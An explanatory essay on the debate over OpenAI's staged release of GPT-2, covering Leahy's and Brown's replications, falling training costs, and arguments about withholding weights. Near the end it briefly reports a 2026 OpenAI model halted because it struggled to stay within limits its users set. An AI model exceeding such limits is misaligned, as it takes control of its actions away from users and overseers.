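The first well-known attempt came in June 2019 from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), a Google programme for researchers gave him free use of a machine with 512 TPU cores, and the programme's staff usually gave him more computing power when he told them he had run out. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about a week, with interruptions. By Karpathy's figures, this used roughly twice as much computing power as OpenAI had, and it would have cost a paying customer tens of thousands of dollars.

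Leahy had never worked with TPUs or with models of GPT-2's type. He spent about 200 hours on the project, and €600–800 of his own money on collecting the text and testing the code. He also published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's medium version, technically the largest GPT-2 anyone could download. He announced that he would publish the full-size model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

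Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with Leahy for about an hour. He thought better of OpenAI afterward but still meant to publish. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, changed his mind. Six days after his first posts, Leahy announced that he would keep the model to himself. He stood by most of his original case, but he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers should be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. He thought that if a student overrode the first laboratory to ask for a delay, other laboratories would find it harder to ask for one later.

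Meanwhile, with OpenAI's help, Leahy had found out that his model was much worse than GPT-2. The comparison used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\text{score}}$$

Here the score is the average log probability of the words, which some detectors also use.

| Test text | Largest GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Smallest GPT-2 |
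|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 29.41 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 35.13 |
| PTB (newspaper articles) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 65.85 |

On LAMBADA, GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12%, compared with less than 1% for Leahy's model. His model did worse on all three tests than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. The smallest GPT-2's scores come from Radford and colleagues' paper.

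This discovery at first made Leahy more inclined to publish, since such a weak model could hardly do much harm. He decided against it and called that decision mostly symbolic, though he thought someone might save computing time by building a better model from his.

### Same size, different quality

Leahy had the right number of parameters and more than enough hardware, so the difference must have come from how he trained the model. He had to guess many of the details because OpenAI hadn't published its training code. He didn't know OpenAI's learning rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. He also adjusted the parameters by a different method, because OpenAI's needed too much memory. His text came from newer Reddit links, and he fed the model long documents more often than short ones. Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but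 he stopped without fixing them, so nobody learned which mattered most.

Withholding the training code slowed down at least one capable amateur. Parameter counts are a poor way to tell whether a copy is dangerous. Leahy announced his model before evaluating it properly, and his test code let training text mix with test text, which normally makes a model look better than it is. For a few days, people argued about whether he should publish the model, which was not actually a replica of GPT-2.

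### OpenGPT-2

A group at Brown University succeeded that August and published its model. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues describe the work in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students who had no previous experience with language models. They avoided much of Leahy's guesswork by starting from Grover's published code. They changed it to train on plain text, as GPT-2 had, and kept nearly all of Grover's settings, which had already worked on a model of the same size.

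They collected their own version of OpenAI's training text, using much the same rules about Reddit votes and Wikipedia, and kept only pages in English. To remove near-copies, they compared the five-word sequences in each document and dropped documents more than half alike. They also left out very short pages, which tended to be badly written, and published the collection so that other groups wouldn't have to repeat this work.

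The computing was worth about $50,000, the same as Howard's first estimate, but Google provided it free, as it had for Leahy. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the test sets, despite the differences in training text. They had tried several times, without success, to ask OpenAI about details of the model and its evaluation.

Their sample output has familiar weaknesses. The prompt is an emphatic denial that recycling is good for the world. The generated text first agrees, then proposes better ways to recycle, and finally invites the reader to join a recycling network. A campaign that wanted a thousand comments against a recycling scheme could not have used this text.

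Gokaslan and Cohen published the model partly to show that if two beginners could build it, so could an overwhelming number of others. They argued that OpenAI's delay depended on replication being hard. Like Grover's developers, they also thought that defenders needed such models to detect generated text. Leahy had shown that someone able to publish a copy might choose not to, but the model would stay secret only if everyone able to publish held back. By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had built similar models. If five groups had each had an independent one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance of at least one doing so would have been about 67%.

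### How many months, and for whom

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in mid-February, and anyone could download OpenGPT-2 from August, so OpenAI's decision kept models of this size and quality from the general public for about six months. OpenAI held back its own largest version until November, but by then a comparable model was already public. Solaiman and colleagues also mention CTRL, a large model that the software company Salesforce had published in the meantime, which gave users more control over the text than GPT-2 did. For someone who needed reviews with a particular star rating, this control may have been more useful than GPT-2's general fluency.

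Attackers with money didn't have to wait for OpenGPT-2. Howard thought the most likely misuse was by a foreign government that would spend $100,000 to expand its disinformation campaigns. That would have been a small expense even for a private campaign. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on its net neutrality comments in 2017. An organisation like that could have hired experienced engineers and had its own model in perhaps two to four months. A university team had trained Grover, a model of the same size, by about the end of May, which supports this estimate. Zellers argued that a serious adversary probably wouldn't bother with a published research model and could afford to train a much bigger one. Nobody knows whether any government did this in 2019.

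The delay mattered more for people with some programming skill but no budget. Web spammers are the clearest example, since they needed many different texts and could have saved a lot on writing. A large operation could perhaps have paid $100,000, but it could also have used the small GPT-2 for free, and that model was probably good enough for pages that only had to hold a link. Spammers probably couldn't have used Google's free computing, because they would have had to tell its staff what they were working on, or lie about it.

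For other abusers, the delay made almost no difference. Adelani's fake reviews and Weiss's fake Medicaid comments both came from the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day. Ordinary email spammers gained so little from cheaper writing that they had no reason to train a model or wait for one.

The delay also protected people only from misuse that required the full model, whose advantage over the public versions shrank with each release. In the Cornell tests, readers found stories by the 774-million-parameter model almost as believable as those by the largest one. OpenAI released the 774-million version shortly before OpenGPT-2 came out, so the Brown students gave abusers only slightly better text than they could already get from OpenAI's model.

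The time needed to build the same model, six months for most people and two to four months for the best funded, is close to what Howard had predicted. Leahy's failure suggests that it could easily have taken longer if Zellers and colleagues hadn't published Grover's code, which gave the Brown students settings that worked. How long a model stays exclusive therefore depends partly on what other laboratories publish, which its developer can't control.

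### What it costs in 2026

In January 2026 Karpathy spent about three hours training a model that slightly outscored GPT-2. He used a single rented server with 8 GPUs, which cost $73 at $24 an hour. He calculated that this was about 1/600 of the 2019 cost, and that the cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year (quoted in Willison, 2026). He compared the models using CORE, a combined score from 22 tests, on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. Most of these tests require answers rather than essays, so a model that matches GPT-2's score may not write equally convincing pages.

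Karpathy credits better chips, software, training methods and training text, which consists of web pages chosen for their educational value. Many of the improvements came from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-class model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants cut the time 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, so newer chips explain only part of the saving. By 14 March, the record for matching the full GPT-2 was down to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. That comes to about $40 at Karpathy's hourly rate.

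If the price had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, GPT-2 would have cost about $17,000 to train in 2020 and $1,100 in 2023. So even if OpenAI had never released the weights and no other laboratory had published a copy, a hobbyist could have afforded to train the model within about four years.

People with slightly more to spend can now do much better than GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes building a 3.8-billion-parameter model in the evenings. The final training took 43 hours on rented GPUs, and the model's CORE score of 0.384 is far above GPT-2's. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports training 2-billion-parameter models on gaming GPUs, and estimates that matching Qwen2-1.5B, a Chinese model from 2024 about the size of GPT-2, would cost about $4,400. That is a tenth of what OpenAI's training run cost in 2019, for a much more capable model. Chen published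 the code, data and weights, so an abuser could use such a model without paying to train one.

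## The arguments for and against withholding the weights

In 2019, some of OpenAI's critics thought GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, while others thought the public needed it to defend itself. OpenAI's supporters disagreed about whether withholding the weights would prevent misuse or was mainly good practice for the future.

### Public awareness and Photoshop

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued for releasing the full model. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked videos. Governments have to restrict uranium because knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. But Zhang argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, so he wanted as many people as possible to know.

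Zhang's main example is photo editing. Stalin had his enemies executed and erased from historical photographs, and propagandists rewrote protesters' signs so that the crowd seemed to support the Bolsheviks. This worked because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made editing easy enough for high school students, but everyone knows about it, so he thought it was useful mainly for pranks and short-lived publicity stunts. He expected people to become just as sceptical of generated text.

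Even if awareness protects people, OpenAI could spread it without publishing the weights, and its refusal to publish them had already made headlines. Zhang thought that only specialists read OpenAI's blog, whereas things people build with open code reach a much wider public. He cited thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows invented faces. But the ease of use that lets such a tool educate the public also makes it easy to misuse, and Jack Clark later named the same website as one of the simple tools that led to more abuse of synthetic images.

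Zelikman, replying to Zhang, thought losing trust in text would do more damage than losing trust in photographs, because people tell one another most things in words and use pictures mainly to back them up. He considered several ways to adapt. People could listen only to those they trust, but that creates echo chambers and can't work in a forum, where strangers talk to each other. They could write longer posts, which GPT-2 was worse at imitating, but few people want to write at length every time they comment, and a better model would soon be able to imitate long posts too.

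Public awareness probably works best against fake news articles, because a sceptical reader can check who published them. TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) argues that one false story in a trusted newspaper does more damage than millions of generated tweets. It gives the example of Macedonian teenagers who spread false political stories around the 2016 American election. Their English was poor and they mostly assembled their stories from other websites, but their sites looked trustworthy.

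Awareness helps less against phishing. People have heard warnings about it for years, yet 10% of those who received a personalised email in the 2026 university trial clicked. An attacker who wants one company password may need only one person to click.

Warning readers does nothing against a link farm, since its pages are meant for a ranking algorithm and have no readers. TechTalks considered the manipulation of ranking and trending algorithms a more genuine threat than fake news stories, though it stressed that an attacker would also need thousands of convincing accounts, created over a year or more.

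With fake comments, awareness protects officials at the expense of honest commenters. In the earlier example, each genuine comment multiplied the odds that most residents support a rule by 1.2. If an official suspects that a share $q$ of the comments is fake, and fake ones are equally likely either way, each comment should multiply the odds by only

$$1.2\,(1-q) + q$$

An official who reads twenty comments and suspects that half are fake would multiply the odds by about 7 instead of 38, even if all twenty are genuine. This suspicion makes the official harder to fool, but it also reduces the influence of real residents.

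### Giving defenders the strongest generator

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, argued in The Gradient that withholding models could make the threat worse. Computer security researchers prepare for attacks by studying the methods an attacker might use. Software can easily detect text from weak generators, so Zellers expected the most effective attacks to come from very strong ones. He thought defenders needed a strong generator to study, which they could also fine-tune to detect generated text. Vanya Cohen, who helped build OpenGPT-2, similarly told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

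Zellers also thought that publishing Grover carried little risk. Propaganda has to stay on message, and he thought neither Grover nor GPT-2 could do this without a lot of human direction. Grover could also recognise GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any. If these models were so easy to detect, defenders didn't urgently need access to them to guard against their output. Zellers answered that a serious adversary would train a bigger model, and researchers had to prepare before that happened.

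But anyone who can download a model to build a detector can also download it to write spam. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that people would use GPT-2 more for good than for harm, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019). Spammers can also use a model the day it is released, whereas a new detector protects nobody until a website adopts it.

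Defenders could do much of their detection work without the weights. OpenAI's published samples were enough to train a detector for ordinary GPT-2 text, but not to study fine-tuned versions. Investigators find link farms and bot networks mostly through links and metadata, which they can analyze without a text generator. Zellers's argument is therefore strongest for fake reviews and comments, where a website may have little evidence besides the text.

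Defenders could also get the weights without a public release. Zellers rejected one compromise, a website where researchers could try a model but not download it, because he thought it would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research. But his team published the smaller versions of Grover and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. OpenAI had named only four partners by August, although each extra partner increases the risk of a leak.

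Zellers was not happy with this arrangement either. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and his team had made up the rules by itself. He suggested that researchers first publish the code with a smaller model, and that reviewers then vote on whether to release the full weights.

### Attackers who could train their own

Howard argued that withholding GPT-2 would hardly hinder the well-funded attackers he feared most, but would keep the model from small organisations. He thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation campaigns, and that this would work better if everyone affected could take part. As evidence he cited Wikipedia and open source software, where large groups have been better at building things than at destroying them.

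Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar objection. VentureBeat reports that she said OpenAI's approach hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to computing power, and did little to stop malicious people from building a copy. She added that OpenAI's post and paper made copying easier.

Zelikman accepted much of this, writing that those who could get the most value from such a model were "exactly the ones that would be able to replicate the results". He drew a different conclusion, calling for strict rules on how companies may use text generators. He hoped OpenAI's decision would give lawmakers some time to respond. Clark testified before the US Congress in June 2019, according to The Decoder, but the staged release lasted nine months, which is very little time to pass a law.

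A better reply is that others besides states and large companies could have abused the model. The delay held up web spammers who could program but wouldn't have paid to train a model, although they could already use the small GPT-2.

Relying on cost also shuts out honest people with little money. Vetting can tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the model with some non-profit institutions, under contracts that specified the research.

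If GPT-2 was easy to copy, as some critics said, then withholding it also did less harm, because a delay too short to protect anyone was probably too short to seriously damage research. A more consistent objection is that withholding GPT-2 might lead other laboratories to withhold models that are much harder to copy.

### A weak model and a publicity stunt

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. He pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the best of several outputs and also a flattering prompt, since a sentence that would normally be nonsense may fit into a story about talking unicorns. The sample still contradicted itself, because the prompt describes a new discovery but GPT-2 soon writes that the mystery has lasted almost two centuries. Zhang thought that grammatical sentences were no great achievement, since a simple program can already produce postmodernist essays that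 look fine at a glance. He concluded that a malicious person couldn't directly use any of OpenAI's samples.

Zhang later weakened this argument in a correction. Alec Radford of OpenAI had pointed out that Zhang linked to the wrong page of samples, and Zhang accepted that GPT-2's unselected text was much closer to the selected stories than he had thought. The contradictions also matter far less on a page whose only purpose is to hold a link.

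Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument on his blog Approximately Correct. He called GPT-2 good work, but "science-as-usual" that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. He agreed that realistic generated text posed some risk, and had himself trained a network in 2015 to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he was puzzled that OpenAI treated its model as special, because withholding it would achieve nothing if everyone else was about to build the same thing. The first public model of comparable size and quality took about six months, somewhat longer than he had forecast.

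Zelikman cited test results to counter the claim that GPT-2 was nothing new. On the LAMBADA test, the best earlier perplexity was 99, while GPT-2 scored 8.6 and people score between about 1 and 2. The improvement on a set of Wikipedia articles was much smaller, from 18.3 to 17.48, but the earlier model had trained specifically on those articles and GPT-2 hadn't. GPT-2 used a familiar design but was far better at keeping track of a long passage, which matters for generating a whole page.

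Several critics thought OpenAI was seeking attention. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the release a publicity stunt, and Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought OpenAI's concern about misuse could well be genuine, because its staff often spoke about AI getting into the wrong hands. But he also thought OpenAI had a history of using its blog to promote immature work, and that it had probably orchestrated the press coverage, since the big stories appeared at the same time as its post.

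OpenAI planned the press coverage by emailing selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* (2019) describes the emails and calls the practice normal. A laboratory that sincerely feared misuse would probably have briefed the press too, so the emails are weak evidence of a publicity stunt. TechTalks noted that OpenAI was a non-profit and wasn't selling its research, but OpenAI set up a for-profit company the following month.

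Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, but even if it wanted headlines, it could still have been right that GPT-2 would be useful for spam and fake reviews. The accusation is a good reason to ask for evidence, and the critics were right that more was needed, because the February post listed possible misuses without testing how well GPT-2 would work for them.

Howard thought the academics who saw nothing special in GPT-2 had missed the point, because the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that something can be done at all. He had been warning about such models for some time, but most people took no notice until OpenAI showed them the results, and every layperson he talked to was stunned. Similarly, a health communication researcher who had published papers on machine learning in the 1980s commented under Lipton's post that he had no idea these systems could now produce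 such long, coherent passages.

If the demonstration mattered most, as Howard argued, withholding the weights could have only a limited effect, because OpenAI had already taken the most important step on 14 February. Clark made the same point in 2024 about a voice-cloning system that Microsoft had described but not released. He expected someone else to use the capability soon, because Microsoft had shown that it was possible.

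### Openness and reproducibility

Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which uses GPT-2's staged release as a case study, describes openly sharing software as routine in AI research. Researchers can check a result by running the code, and can build on it without starting again. EFF pointed to the large amount of research that had already come out of Google's language model BERT, published less than six months before GPT-2. Zhang added that a laboratory with OpenAI's reputation might not need outside checks, but less honest ones would, and they could now cite OpenAI as an excuse not to share their work.

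EFF mainly criticized how OpenAI had withheld the model, and took no position on whether withholding it was right. OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment. It had also let a few journalists try the full model but not independent researchers, so researchers could not study those risks. EFF thought OpenAI should at least give academics full access and consult outside experts before making such a decision again.

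It also objected to the term "responsible disclosure" because the term implies eventual publication, and in February OpenAI had no date or plan for publishing the full GPT-2. EFF went further and argued that no delay would reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public remained poorly informed. That claim was too strong, because OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to improve detectors and test how readers reacted, although neither result gave society much protection.

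OpenAI's staff knew that withholding the model would prevent some beneficial uses. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, then a researcher there, who was sad about the applications and startups that people could have built with GPT-2. But he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far, and had noticed that people who at first favoured release tended to soften their views after considering the risks more carefully.

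EFF was more worried that other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and the expectation that they would publish it was one of the few pressures on them not to. Zhang likewise hoped that 2019 wouldn't be the year machine learning became a closed field.

Four years later, OpenAI's 98-page paper on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training text. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, quotes the reasons OpenAI gave, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". This was a much greater retreat from openness than the GPT-2 release, when OpenAI had described the model's design and how it chose the text. The 2019 decision wasn't necessarily the cause. By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models, so it would have had a reason to keep their design secret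 even if it had released GPT-2 in full at once. Meanwhile, Meta and others kept publishing weights.

### Practising restraint before the stakes rise

OpenAI had a reason for withholding GPT-2 that didn't depend on the model being very dangerous. In its charter, published the year before, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It presented GPT-2 as a possible early case when it announced the model. Biologists and computer security experts had long debated when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to start doing the same.

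Zelikman found this the most convincing part of OpenAI's case. He called GPT-2 a good "toy example", with real but limited consequences, and thought researchers should use such cases to develop rules before they faced harder ones. He didn't expect good habits to be enough, though. If something is profitable and legal, he wrote, some organisation will eventually do it, so governments would also need to pass laws.

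Connor Leahy came to a similar view when he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. His *Addendum* (2019) explains that releasing even a weak model would have undermined his message that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns.

The risk of practising on a fairly harmless model is that people stop believing the warnings. Suppose a share $\pi$ of new models is truly dangerous, and laboratories withhold all of those along with a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The chance that a withheld model is dangerous is then

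$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and laboratories withhold all the dangerous ones. If they also withhold 5% of the harmless models, 69% of the withheld models are dangerous. If they withhold half of the harmless models, the figure falls to 18%, and the public would have good reason to ignore the laboratories' warnings. OpenAI reduced this risk by admitting that it wasn't sure about its decision, but few headlines conveyed that uncertainty.

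When a reader quoted OpenAI's reasons to him, Lipton replied that he too wanted a serious public discussion of the risks of machine learning, but thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start it. His criticism of the press campaign is fair, but it is less convincing against the staged release, which led to workshops and published recommendations.

Leahy's rule also needs some limit. A company that wants to keep rivals away from a valuable model can always claim safety concerns, and researchers who respected every such claim would have no way to object. The outside consultation that EFF demanded would partly address this, because independent experts could judge whether the concerns were reasonable.

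### Howard's undecided verdict

Howard wrote his article partly because Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, had asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling case for releasing the model. He tried to supply one, but on whether OpenAI should release it, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought both choices had bad outcomes, because publishing the weights would bring misuse sooner, and withholding them would mean fewer defences and less understanding of the problem among the people affected.

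This was a reasonable position the day after the announcement, because the answer depended on how quickly abusers would adopt the model and how much defenders would do with it, and nobody had measured either. Howard also thought a couple of months' warning from a delay would be good, and he didn't want AI researchers to start releasing dangerous tools without any.

Several people on opposite sides would have accepted something similar.

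| | Preferred policy | What they would also accept or wanted to add |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Publish the full model | A short delay, if OpenAI named a date in advance |
| EFF | Give academics full access | Restrictions agreed with a wider group of experts |
| Zellers | Publish research models | Common rules against releasing an attack before there is a defence |
| Zelikman | Withhold the full model | A fixed delay, if the law and the AI community could catch up in that time |
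| Howard | Undecided | A couple of months for people to prepare |

Only Zhang and Zelikman took firm, opposing positions on whether to release GPT-2, and each could imagine agreeing to a temporary delay. OpenAI could probably have avoided some criticism by announcing in February when the delay would end and by giving independent researchers access before journalists. It couldn't have satisfied people who thought GPT-2 was harmless, since they saw no reason to wait.

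### Clark's retrospective

Jack Clark publicly defended OpenAI's decision in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. In June 2024, he recalled in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI* that critics had seen the GPT-2 release as odd marketing for a trinket, an insult to academic norms, or the work of young people making claims about a world they didn't understand.

Clark concluded that OpenAI had correctly predicted what people would do with language models but had expected it too soon. Every misuse on the February list had happened, mostly with much better models released far later, and he thought the effects had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected. The list had left out the most disruptive use, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online, although OpenAI's November report briefly mentioned web spam.

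He blamed part of the error on how OpenAI had imagined its adversaries. Its staff had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few groups had that much skill and money. By his account, OpenAI had worried too much about the quality of the text and not enough about convenience, since widespread abuse came only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use.

He also thought OpenAI should have run more experiments. For example, it had warned that people could use GPT-2 to impersonate others but hadn't tested this. The study of how readers reacted to fake news stories was more helpful, because it gave people a result to discuss. The same criticism applies to web spam, which neither OpenAI nor its partners tested.

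Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies of it. He named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover, and thought fewer people would have built such models if they hadn't wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That motive fits OpenGPT-2, since Gokaslan and colleagues wanted to show that the model was easy to replicate. It fits Grover much less well, because Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired his team to share its largest model only with researchers.

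Clark doubted that lasting control had ever been possible, because the cost of training such a model had fallen more than a hundredfold in five years. He put the 2024 price at about $250, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put it at around $20, either of which an ordinary spammer could have afforded.

This also led Clark to warn against using imagined future risks to justify strict rules in the present, since governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He had become sceptical of proposals such as licences for developing AI, though he still supported the GPT-2 post's recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. But he was unsure whether the field was repeating its mistakes, and accepted that strong regulation might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

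A forecast that is five years early can still be useful if people spend the time preparing. Clark's essay is good evidence that OpenAI overestimated GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the next warning will also be premature.

### GPT-2 as a precedent

People brought up GPT-2 again whenever a company held back a model in 2026. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview that April, Romero (2026) wrote in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that the industry had "come full circle". The Decoder made the same comparison but stressed that Anthropic had evidence of real software flaws. It also recalled a 2019 remark by Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release wasn't very useful for GPT-2, because others could easily replicate the work, but might set a precedent for later projects.

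Others cite GPT-2 as a reason to be suspicious of later warnings. In June 2026 a commenter on the forum Hacker News argued that caution had been more justified in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generation would do to society, and that calling Mythos dangerous was a marketing gimmick. Another user asked what a company would have to publish to convince people that its warning was genuine.

The best justification for withholding a model is evidence that outsiders can check. The commenter was right that uncertainty justified some caution in 2019, but wrong to treat Mythos as the weaker case, since developers could confirm the flaws it had found. According to The Decoder, Simon Willison told readers that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted.

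EFF's demand for outside judgment has also come up again. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a new model after it fell short in safety tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it strange that anyone would debate whether to release it.

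The comparison with a car also shows how much the reasons for withholding a model have changed. GPT-2 was dangerous only if somebody used it to deceive people, whereas OpenAI's new model had trouble staying within the limits its users set. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to train new ones.

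Withholding the weights does less to prevent harm from a company's own use of a model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company also has to control its own use of the model. OpenAI could prevent misuse of its copy of GPT-2 by not sharing it, and the dispute was about how long that would help, given that other people could build their own.
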